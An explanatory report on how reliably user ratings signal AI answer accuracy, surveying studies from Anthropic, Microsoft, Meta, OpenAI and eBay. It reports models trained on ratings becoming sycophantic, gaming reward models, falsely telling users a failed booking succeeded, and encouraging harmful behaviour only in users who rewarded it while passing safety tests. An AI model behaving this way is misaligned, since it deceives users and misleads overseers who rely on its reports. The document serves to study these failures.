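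The result still suggests that approval is an unreliable sign of accuracy. The simple formula for the error penalty assumed that users rate an answer with an unnoticed error the same as a correct one. In these logs, conversations in which users accepted a falsehood received higher ratings than the average conversation.

### Why an unaware user doesn't complain

Users can rate a response only on what they know at the time. Someone who sends a bad message often finds out from the reply within hours, and may return to the same chat to say so. But someone who now believes that a neighbour is spying on them, or that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1942, can go years without encountering anything that contradicts the belief. Low ratings are therefore evidence of harms whose consequences users could see, which aren't necessarily the worst ones.

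Even when a user does find out, the analysis may miss it, because it covers the conversation only up to the message that the user rated. The researchers also note that many people who regret following Claude's advice probably never return to say so.

A developer could reduce this problem by asking for a second rating some days later. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says a core part of the problem is the gap between how users see these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards.

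### What else could explain the Claude ratings

Timing could account for some of the difference. Approval of all rated conversations averaged about 83% from June to October 2025, when the label for adopted false beliefs was most common. The study compared each group with a single baseline for the whole period, so a group drawn mostly from those months could have scored about three points above it for that reason alone.

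Topic is a less likely explanation. The researchers considered adjusting for it but found the same pattern in every subject area. However, they couldn't separate the effect of falsehood from that of agreement. Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by validating what they already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. In a different analysis, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance from Claude, and in 25% of those about relationships. Users may well have been rewarding agreement rather than falsehood. This makes little practical difference to a developer who collects ratings, but it means the result may not extend to errors that don't flatter anyone.

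Plain factual errors are mostly missing from the study. The screening model's instructions exclude simple requests for information and list users correcting Claude's errors as a sign of healthy use. The definitions of the two regret labels also exclude regret over a factual error. If a user asked when a bridge opened and got the wrong year, the conversation would probably never have reached the larger model. When the larger model did label a belief as false, the belief was often about something nobody could look up, such as what another person secretly thought.

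The severity labels are fairly rough. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), and the comparison with thumbs ratings depends on the line between mild and moderate. A conversation that a human rated mild and Opus 4.5 rated moderate would count toward that 95% but end up in the wrong group.

People who rate conversations are also an unusual sample of users. At the peak in August 2025, about 1% of rated conversations had the label for adopted false beliefs, compared with 0.048% of a random sample from December 2025. The dates differ, and the researchers warn against comparing the levels directly. But a twentyfold gap suggests that people who adopt false beliefs rate conversations unusually often, or at least have more chances to, because their conversations can run to dozens of exchanges.

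The monthly figures show how hard it is to interpret a rising approval rate. Approval rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, which could reflect better answers. But over roughly the same period, the share of rated conversations about coding fell, the share about personal subjects rose, and potential disempowerment became more common. The researchers suggest that better models may have prompted fewer complaints about basic failures, which would change the mix of conversations that people rate. Claude probably became more accurate during that time, but the thumbs ratings can't confirm it.

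The researchers also tested whether a model trained to score answers would favour the same ones as users did. They used a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It scored up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. So a developer doesn't have to pass on everything that users reward, though this preference model didn't reliably discourage such answers either.

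### Checking ratings against automatic labels

Thumbs ratings look more reliable in Microsoft's logs. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024 in which the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once. Language models matched the conversations to a list of 332 work activities and judged whether Copilot had completed the user's task. Activities with a higher completion rate also got a higher share of thumbs-up, with a correlation above 0.75. Copilot scored low on both measures for creating images and analysing data.

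Ratings can therefore help a developer find the kinds of task that go wrong. But average ratings can correlate strongly with completion rates even when individual votes are weak evidence of whether a task succeeded. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70% of completed tasks and 50% of failed ones (invented figures). Activities that the assistant completes 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would then get 68%, 60% and 54% approval. Across activities, completion and approval would be perfectly correlated. Yet in the activity with a 50% completion rate, a thumbs-down would raise the chance that the task had failed only from 50% to 62.5%.

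A bigger problem is that a completed task can still contain factual errors. The model judged completion by reading the conversation, so it and the user can both miss a plausible wrong date, and their agreement then makes the rating look more valid than it is. Users often miss errors in explanations, though they can see at once when an image is wrong. Explaining was among the activities Copilot appeared to do best, but some of the explanations counted as successes may have contained errors that neither the user nor the model could see.

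Tomlinson and colleagues expected people to rate some tasks much more readily than others, so they based most of their analysis on a random sample of about 100,000 conversations, separate from the rated ones.

Human judges don't agree much about whether a conversation went well, either. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

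A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. People judging whether an assistant had completed the task in a set of public conversations had a kappa of 0.25, and agreement between people and the model used in the Copilot study ranged from 0.12 to 0.29. Agreement was also low for ChatGPT's logs, where human judges of interaction quality had a kappa of just 0.13. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* criticises a 2025 study of those logs, which has the same title, for validating its automatic labels on only 149 conversations.

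If two judges each call 80% of conversations successful, they will agree 68% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.13 then corresponds to about 72% agreement, and a kappa of 0.25 to 76%. Labels this noisy can still be useful in bulk, but they are a poor standard for checking individual thumbs ratings. When a user clicks thumbs-down on an interaction that is labeled good, either the rating or the label could easily be wrong, and finding out which requires checking the facts.

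### How often users push back, and why

People agree much more about whether a user is complaining. When two researchers on Liu's team separately labelled about 54 conversations, their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind it was.

Liu and colleagues' best-known result, that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, probably overstates how often people push back in everyday use. Their Chatbot Arena conversations were ones in which earlier researchers had already found feedback. They picked the rest at random from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. The rate was even higher in WildChat, where 30 of 34 users gave feedback in their second message, compared with 43 of 74 in the Arena conversations.

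The sample has only 34 conversations, all of which continued past the first answer, so it excludes people who got what they wanted and left. The definition of feedback is also broad enough to include requests for information that the first answer left out, which some people would call follow-up questions.

To study why people push back, Liu and colleagues used a model to pick out messages containing praise or criticism and compared what came before them with random messages from the same logs. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in all the groups and were about as common before praise as before criticism, so most complaints were about the content of answers rather than refusals. Criticism tended to follow slightly worse prompts in the Arena conversations but not in WildChat, which suggests that some of the Arena complaints began with an unclear question.

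Praise turned out to be a strange signal. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and when Liu and colleagues read some of the conversations, they found users praising the assistant for going along with requests that it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every answer that got praise would be rewarding some of those. (About four in ten of the messages that the model flagged weren't feedback at all, so the real differences between the groups could be larger than the measured ones.)

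None of the categories separates factual corrections from other complaints. "That's the wrong year" and "that's the wrong format" can both count as pointing out an error.

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve a model using the complaints. They found that an earlier method, which trained models towards answers that users had praised and away from answers they had criticised, could make a model worse. Instead, they gave the criticised answer and the complaint to a stronger model, had it write a better answer, and used the new answers for training. This helped on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written for the test, but not on WildBench, which has longer, more complex questions.

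One of their comparisons suggests a reason. For complaints from the Arena, they used a reward model to compare each rewritten answer with one that the same stronger model had written from scratch without the complaint. The reward model chose the rewritten answer 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it wasn't. Using the complaint seems to have fitted the answer to one person's wishes, like the request for a vegan pasta recipe, at the expense of what most people asking the question would want. That may do little damage on a short question, which can be answered in only a few ways. On a long task, different users are likely to want different things, and one person's preference can be wrong for everyone else in more ways.

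This problem should affect factual corrections less, since the right year for the bridge is the same for everyone. The mixed training result is therefore weaker evidence against learning from factual corrections than against learning from complaints in general. To test learning from factual corrections directly, a developer would first have to separate out the factual complaints and check which were right.

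### Trouble in a quarter of a million Claude conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, is the largest recent study of how conversations go wrong. It uses a random sample of 249,834 conversations from Claude's website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample covers the free and paid consumer plans but not Claude Code or other agent products.

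The Stanford researchers wrote the questions and definitions, and Anthropic ran them through its own analysis tool. The researchers received totals and short descriptions of groups of conversations, but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic says that Claude answers most of the questions and that the tool drops any group below a minimum size. Anthropic had a contractual right to review the work, although it says it wanted its outside partners to have as much independence as possible.

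Shao and colleagues found "friction", which they define as anything that impedes the user's progress, from a vague request to a wrong answer, in 49.7% of the conversations. The most common source, at 42.0% of the conversations with friction, was the user leaving something unclear and Claude misreading it. Limits on what Claude could do accounted for 28.5%, unclear requests alone for 18.8%, and hallucination for 8.3%.

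A made-up statement is the cause in only about one in twelve conversations that run into trouble. These make up about 4% of all conversations, or roughly 10,000 in this sample. A developer who treated every sign of dissatisfaction as a possible factual error would spend most of the time investigating misunderstandings. But two weeks of sampled conversations would still yield thousands worth checking, and many of those users probably never clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

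The 4% isn't an estimate of how often Claude hallucinated, because an error that nobody notices causes no friction. If every one of these cases were a real error that the user had noticed, and users noticed 60% of such errors, about 7% of conversations would have contained one. If users noticed only 30%, about 14% would have. These figures are rough, because some users complain about correct answers and the labelling model may have spotted errors that users missed. Claude was also judging its own conversations, so it probably missed some of the errors that fooled the user.

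There is little evidence on how accurate these labels are. For each question, the Stanford researchers labelled ten public conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude Haiku 4.5's, which matched 56% of the time at first. They then rewrote the model's instructions until it matched all of their labels on the same conversations, so the final score doesn't show how well the instructions work on new ones. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 75%. Shao and colleagues also ran the labels on 10,000 public conversations, but they tested only whether the labels varied enough to be informative, not whether they were correct.

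With that caution, users seem fairly persistent. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, they took some active step to fix the problem, and in about half they directly repaired the misunderstanding, for example by correcting Claude or supplying missing material. Friction was labeled "productive" in 76.8% of the conversations in which users corrected a factual error, although a conversation in which Claude gave in to a mistaken correction might get the same label. The active steps weren't necessarily justified either, since they include pressuring Claude to get past a refusal.

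The logs also leave out some users who gave up. Users started over within the same chat in only 0.8% of the conversations with friction. This figure excludes people who opened a new chat or switched to another model, as the experienced users interviewed by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues often did.

How people treat Claude's answers also changes with the stakes, and not always in the way a developer would hope. The share of users who used an answer unchanged fell from 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones, such as contracts and regulatory filings. But the share who mainly reworked the answer also fell, from 60% for the second most serious group of tasks to 52% for the high-stakes group. Criticism fell too, while the share who mainly asked Claude to explain itself rose from 11% to 21%.

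Asking for an explanation is sensible with a legal document, but it may also mean that these users couldn't judge the answer themselves and were relying on Claude to explain why it was right. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. If so, a shortage of corrections on legal or financial questions would be poor evidence that the answers were accurate.

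## What happened when models were trained on user ratings

Several companies and researchers have trained models on user ratings and published the results. The best-known case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI had used ratings both as part of the training reward and as evidence for releasing the update.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, the April update combined the new signal based on thumbs ratings with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

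Testing changes separately can miss their combined effect. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer and two new signals each add 1.2 points. With either new signal alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.8 points less than a plain one, but with both it scores 0.4 points more, and training starts to favour flattery.

The finished update did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Its results on the usual tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users preferred this version's answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily.

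Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. That response was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by those ratings. Users' liking for flattery would have distorted both steps in the same direction.

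OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model with every chat) to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

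User feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as the update came out, and the company was monitoring feedback that weekend. They were complaining about a pattern across many answers. A thumbs rating covers only one answer, so it may miss that compliments a user likes at first become irritating when repeated.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. By August it had changed how it uses feedback, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which doesn't describe the change. Long-term measures may not be enough, though, since the sycophantic version was also better at bringing people back each day.

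How much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy is unclear. OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, but it still calls the signal "often useful". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the version it restored was also too sycophantic, and that version predated the extra thumbs signal. Comparing the update with an otherwise identical one trained without that signal would settle the matter, but OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

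OpenAI also published no measurement of factual accuracy before and after the update. Accuracy may not have fallen at all, since the candidates in the A/B test were those that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases, though it has since said that hallucination can block a release. The case is strong evidence that good ratings can hide sycophancy, and fairly good evidence that training on ratings can contribute to it. It bears on factual errors only indirectly, in that a model that agrees too readily will also agree with users' mistakes.

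### Training a model to earn hearts

In research published by Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how likely a message was to get a heart, a reaction that Meta AI users occasionally add. They trained it on a million messages, a tenth of which had received hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely associated with new users still being active in their second week.

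The reward model predicted users' reactions very well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions produced in A/B tests. A developer could use such scores to predict, before a release, whether a new version will get more hearts.

The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

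| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million messages (approximate) | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

As hearts went up, the helpfulness score went down. That score comes from a separate reward model, which learned from expert annotators' choices between answers. If it is on the usual Bradley–Terry scale, the drop from 1.53 to 1.28 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer roughly 56% of the time. (The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain. Meta assigned whole users to each version but calculated the margin of error as if every message were independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is.)

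People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. This is why the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason or said goodbye in message after message. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

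Han and colleagues report in an appendix that they read through messages that had received hearts and found that some were factual answers users apparently thought were correct. The raw reactions may therefore have contained a little information about accuracy. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they concluded that it was probably only useful for improving tone or style. They recommend combining it with separate factuality checks.

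Several things probably contributed to this. Users mostly give hearts for warmth, and they often can't tell whether an answer is right. The training data also treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although almost all correct answers get no heart. And the reward model had only 8 billion parameters, against the assistant's 70 billion, so it would often have lacked the information to detect an error. Even if every user voted down every wrong date, a reward model could penalise a new wrong date only if it could identify it as wrong.

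The simplicity of one-click ratings is probably not the main problem. Han and colleagues took a public dataset in which people had chosen between two answers, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it good or bad, as if someone had voted on it alone. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs. Single votes can therefore train a reward model almost as well as comparisons, provided that people vote on the quality the developer cares about.

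### Thumbs-up as a target and as a ranking

Meta ran into similar problems with an entertainment product that lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the 15 versions of the model behind it. The main part of the reward came from a preference model that learned from comparisons made by trained annotators. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback.

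In a small study, predicted thumbs-up votes largely agreed with the preference model on which versions were better. But Meta found the predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning because the votes had four biases that training could exploit.

The first is that users often give a thumbs-up only to the final answer. A reward model trained on their votes therefore scores a long answer higher than a clarifying question. This could cause factual errors as well as annoyance, because the most common source of trouble in the Stanford study was Claude misreading unclear requests.

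People also tend to vote at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The reward model then learns to score flattery highly, a problem Meta compares to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Much the same problem arose when users gave hearts to goodbyes.

The balance of positive and negative votes also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose, for illustration, 90% of votes on role-play are positive and 60% of votes on images are. A reward model can then predict votes fairly well just by distinguishing role-play from image generation, without learning what makes one answer better than another.

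Finally, satisfaction carries over from earlier turns. Meta's reward models gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed before the latest answer and too little to the answer itself. If this happened with an assistant, a wrong date in a pleasant conversation could get a high score because of earlier answers.

Meta also cites the failure of its twelfth version, V12. It tracks progress partly by measuring how often its reward models prefer a new version's answers to the previous version's. On user traffic, successful versions typically won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. V12 won 70.7%, but only 43.7% on traffic from internal testing. In the A/B test, it barely changed how regularly people used the product (+0.05%) and reduced how much they used it by 2.9%. V11 had raised these measures by 4.5% and 18.2%.

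Training had pushed V12 towards answers that scored well with the reward models but didn't engage real users. This could happen with any learned score, and Meta doesn't say how much the predicted votes contributed to V12's reward, so V12 is not clear evidence against thumbs ratings. Meta's remedy wasn't specific to thumbs ratings either. It now aims to keep the win rate below 65%, and the later versions did better.

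Meta still uses the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, along with the predicted chance that the user continues the chat, to help rank candidate answers. A model writes several answers to a real prompt, and the next version is trained to imitate the highest-ranked answer if its score is high enough. Meta dropped the thumbs-down model, which might seem a more natural way to find errors, because it didn't perform consistently enough.

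Ranking limits the damage that a biased score can do in one round. If flattering answers make up 1% of the candidates and the score always ranks them highest, choosing the best of four raises their share to about 4%. But the effect compounds if each new model copies the winners exactly, and the share reaches about 15% after two rounds, 47% after three and 92% after four. Han and colleagues also trained their assistant by repeatedly choosing the best of four answers, over roughly 10,000 steps, which led to the goodbyes. Meta's character product uses the predicted votes as only one of several scores and tests each version on users before moving on.

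Accuracy was a secondary concern for a product meant to entertain, but Meta did test general knowledge. The seventh version scored 79.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it started from. On a difficult mathematics test, the score fell from 68.0% to 50.5%. User ratings probably contributed little to these declines, because the seventh version came before the public launch and Meta had trained it mainly on annotators' preferences. Meta's published scores stop at that version, so they don't show how accuracy changed once millions of users were voting.

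### Star ratings that were no better than random

An older study from eBay did measure correctness before and after training on real users' ratings. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) examined product titles that eBay had automatically translated from English into Spanish. Shoppers could hover over a translation to see the original title and could rate the translation from one to five stars. The researchers had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

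Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same translations, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). This is partly because the experts barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.12), so their ratings are a poor standard. A different group of three, asked whether they agreed with the shoppers' ratings, was more consistent and agreed with 42.3% of them. This group tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones, so low ratings were especially unreliable as a sign of a bad translation. Shoppers gave one title for a set of bean seeds an average of one star, while the experts gave it 4.66. Some shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or their experience of buying it.

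The researchers then used the ratings to train a translation model that had never seen product titles. They measured the results with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches one written by a person:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.4 |
| Star ratings as the reward | 28.2 |
| Randomised ratings as the reward | 28.2 |
| Imitating translations with five stars | 34.4 |
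| Imitating the same number of random translations | 34.2 |
| Imitating all the translations | 34.5 |

Imitating five-star translations raised the score by six points, but imitating randomly chosen ones raised it almost as much. The model benefited from practice on product titles, and the stars had no detectable additional effect. Without the comparisons against random translations and randomised ratings, the training could have looked like a success. One of the methods also raised a reward model's predicted ratings without improving the translations, because the reward model greatly overestimated the quality of some badly flawed ones.

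Searches were more useful than star ratings because each one identified a particular word and came from someone who needed the right product. If a Spanish shopper searches for "candado bicicleta" and clicks on a bicycle lock whose translated title uses "cerradura" for "lock", the search shows that "candado" would have been a better word. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for using the words in shoppers' searches. Its titles scored 68 on a measure of how well they matched those words, compared with 63 for a model trained on the same titles without this reward. BLEU rose by only about 0.1 points, so the benefit was mostly in vocabulary.

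### When users cannot see the outcome

Some feedback is misleading because the user can't know what the assistant did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users. They repeatedly trained small models on the conversations that the simulated users had rated best and worst.

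In one test, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded, a factual error that the ratings directly rewarded. At other times it continued without mentioning the booking error or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

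The researchers had another model remove problematic conversations from the training data. For bookings, this stopped the assistant from claiming success, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, which was harder to detect.

In another test, which used therapy-like conversations, most simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when these few were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average approval rate would not reveal this, and neither would ordinary safety tests, since the trained models often scored about the same as before on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

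These experiments show what training on ratings can do, but they don't measure how often it happens. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The booking result depends least on unrealistic feedback, because people would naturally prefer to hear that a booking has succeeded if they can't check. But a real user would find out at the airport that the booking had failed, so ratings collected after the trip would be very different.

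*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested more directly whether it matters that users can see the outcome. Small models worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one set-up, a separate model chose these attempts by reading the user's reaction. The tasks had known outcomes, so Kongsilp could check whether each apparent success was real.

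In customer-service tasks where the customer could see only the conversation, 80% of the attempts chosen for training were failures. The separate model had read the reactions correctly. The customers had thanked the assistant because they didn't know it had failed.

Reactions were more useful in a simulated shop, where users knew what the assistant had bought for them. But one version of the model that read these reactions mistook polite remarks from users who were giving up for signs of success, and three of its five runs collapsed. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes, but then they slowly got worse, apparently because clear verdicts were too rare to provide enough training examples.

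Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models did worse when more of their training examples were failures (correlation −0.81). A few bad examples probably harmed these models more than they would harm a commercial assistant, because the models were tiny and attempted only 30 tasks a day.

### Which uses worked

The cases differ in what the developers did with the ratings and in whether they checked the results for correctness:

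| Case | Use of ratings | Result | Correctness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Extra reward in training, and evidence for release | Sycophancy, withdrawn within days | Not published |
| Meta AI | Forecasting hearts | Accurate forecasts | Not relevant to the forecast |
| Meta AI | Reward in training | More hearts, less helpful answers | Not published |
| Meta's AI characters | Ranking candidate answers | Meta still uses it | Published only up to the seventh version |
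| eBay | Reward in training | No better than random ratings | Measured, no improvement |
| Simulated bookings | Labels for training | False confirmations | Measured, became less truthful |
| Simulated shop | Choosing training examples | Worked for two weeks when reactions were clear | Measured, improved and then declined |

Ratings were most reliable for predicting other ratings. A company can use them to forecast whether people will like a new version, but the forecast could be just as accurate for a likeable model that makes more mistakes. Using ratings to rank answers also seems reasonably safe when other scores have more influence and someone tests the result. Most of the failures came from training directly on a score that users could raise without knowing whether the answer was right.

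No published test shows whether training on ratings made any of the three commercial chatbots' answers more or less accurate. The eBay study did test this for translations, but its results do not show that thumbs ratings of AI answers are equally uninformative. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants disliked wrong answers several times as often as correct ones. The eBay shoppers were looking at strings of product keywords and had less reason to think about accuracy.

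The cases are probably not typical, either. OpenAI explained its use of thumbs ratings in detail only after a public failure, and companies rarely describe routine training that goes well. OpenAI may have had more success using user reports to reduce GPT-4's hallucinations. But users identified the problem in those reports, which were only part of the training data, so the result is weak evidence of what thumbs ratings could have achieved alone.

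A developer could test whether user ratings contain usable information about accuracy by repeating eBay's comparison. The developer would train one copy of a model on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and another on the same ratings shuffled at random among the answers, then test both on questions with known answers. If the copy trained on real ratings made fewer factual errors, the ratings must have contained such information. If it made more, training on them must have reinforced something that users liked better than accuracy.

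## Error reports that are checked before use

Most of the failures in training came from rewarding models based on feedback that nobody had checked. A developer can instead treat an error report as a sign that an answer may be wrong, and check the answer before changing anything.

### OpenAI's flagged set

OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model, removes identifying details, and measures how often newer models get facts wrong in the same conversations. In its announcement of GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared that model with GPT-5.2. It published later results in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model for ChatGPT, and in three system cards, which describe how it tested each model: *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

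| Model | Compared with | Individual claims | Answers with any error | Repeats of the flagged error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 33% less likely to be false | 18% fewer | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 23% more likely to be correct | 3% fewer | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Not given | Slightly fewer | Significantly fewer |
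| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | Substantially fewer | Significantly fewer |

OpenAI attributes the apparent inconsistency between GPT-5.5's two results to the model making more factual claims per answer, which gives each answer more chances to contain an error. In an invented example, GPT-5.4 makes ten claims per answer, each with a 5% chance of being false, so about 40% of its answers contain an error. If GPT-5.5 also makes ten claims per answer, but each is 23% less likely to be false, the figure drops to about 32%. If it makes twelve or thirteen, the figure is about 39%, close to GPT-5.4's.

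This example treats "23% more likely to be correct" as 23% fewer false claims, which may not be what OpenAI meant. Taken literally, the wording describes a much bigger improvement. If 75% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, 92% of GPT-5.5's would be, and the share of false claims would have fallen by more than two-thirds.

A developer can improve either measure without adding to the model's knowledge. If an answer has one false claim in ten, adding ten obviously true claims halves the share that are false, but the user still reads the false one. Making fewer claims per answer reduces the number of answers with an error. GPT-5.5 Instant gives shorter answers than its predecessor, so some of its 37.3% improvement may come from making fewer claims, if OpenAI counted false claims rather than calculating their share.

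Checking whether a model repeats a flagged error is easier than checking for all errors, because the grader has to look for only one statement. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. One explanation is that new errors replaced many of the old ones.

This measure depends on the user having been right, though. Suppose ChatGPT answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a user reports this as an error, believing it is Sydney. If the report goes into the flagged set unchecked, a model that correctly answers Canberra will be counted as repeating the error, and a model that answers Sydney will pass. OpenAI doesn't say in its descriptions of the test whether anyone confirms each report first. Comparing the two measures would help to find mistaken reports. If a new model repeats the flagged statement and a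 careful grader finds nothing wrong with the answer, the user was probably mistaken.

### Why a model looks better on its own failures

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 30% of the time. A user reports one of the wrong answers, and the developer adds the conversation to the flagged set. The original answer was wrong by definition, but if the developer runs the same model again, it has a 70% chance of getting the question right. Across many such questions, the rerun would produce about 70% fewer errors than the original answers, even though nobody had changed the model.

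Real collections mix easy and hard questions. As another invented example, take 900 questions that a model gets wrong 2% of the time and 100 that it gets wrong 50% of the time. If the model answers each question once, it gives about 68 wrong answers, 18 to easy questions and 50 to hard ones. Suppose users report them all. When the developer reruns the model on those 68 questions, it gets about 25 wrong, or 37%. The general formula, if users are equally likely to report any error, is:

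error rate on rerun = average of *p*² / average of *p*

Here *p* is the model's chance of getting each question wrong, and the averages cover all questions users asked, not just the reported ones.

A developer could misread the rerun in two opposite ways. One is to conclude that the model has eliminated 63% of its errors, although the model is unchanged. The other is to take 37% as the model's usual error rate, which is over five times its actual rate of 6.8% across all the questions.

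To measure real progress, the developer has to rerun the old model and compare the new model's results with that rerun. OpenAI appears to do this. Its system cards state that comparison figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, and GPT-5.5's 3% improvement is far too small to have come from a comparison with answers that were all wrong.

Rerunning the old model still doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, because the test uses questions that model finds hard. A second model might also get 6.8% of all questions wrong but struggle with an unrelated set. On the first model's 68 failures, the second would get about 6.8% wrong, while the first would get 37% wrong when rerun. The second model would appear to make 82% fewer errors even though the two are equally accurate. Successive models from one company probably share many weaknesses, so the distortion should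 be smaller in practice. It could still explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's success at not repeating flagged errors, if many of the reports were about GPT-5.5.

A developer can reduce this bias by using an equal number of reports about each model being compared, or by using only reports about a third model. The developer also has to keep the test conversations out of the training data, or the new model may learn the answers to those questions without becoming more accurate on others. OpenAI says only that the reports come from users of its "prior models", and doesn't mention in its descriptions of the test whether it trains on the same conversations.

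### Why the flagged set isn't an error rate

OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that it expects error rates to be much higher on flagged conversations than in ordinary use. Flagged conversations over-represent questions that are hard for models. They also cannot show whether a new model makes more of the errors that users miss.

OpenAI also uses a method it calls deployment simulation to estimate what a new model will do in ordinary use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who let their data be used to improve models, and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. An automatic system then labelled problems such as fabricated facts.

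OpenAI compared these answers with fresh ones from GPT-5.5, not with the originals. It also compared GPT-5.5's fresh and original answers, which should have had about the same rate of each problem. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5, which gives a rough idea of how much error the method introduces.

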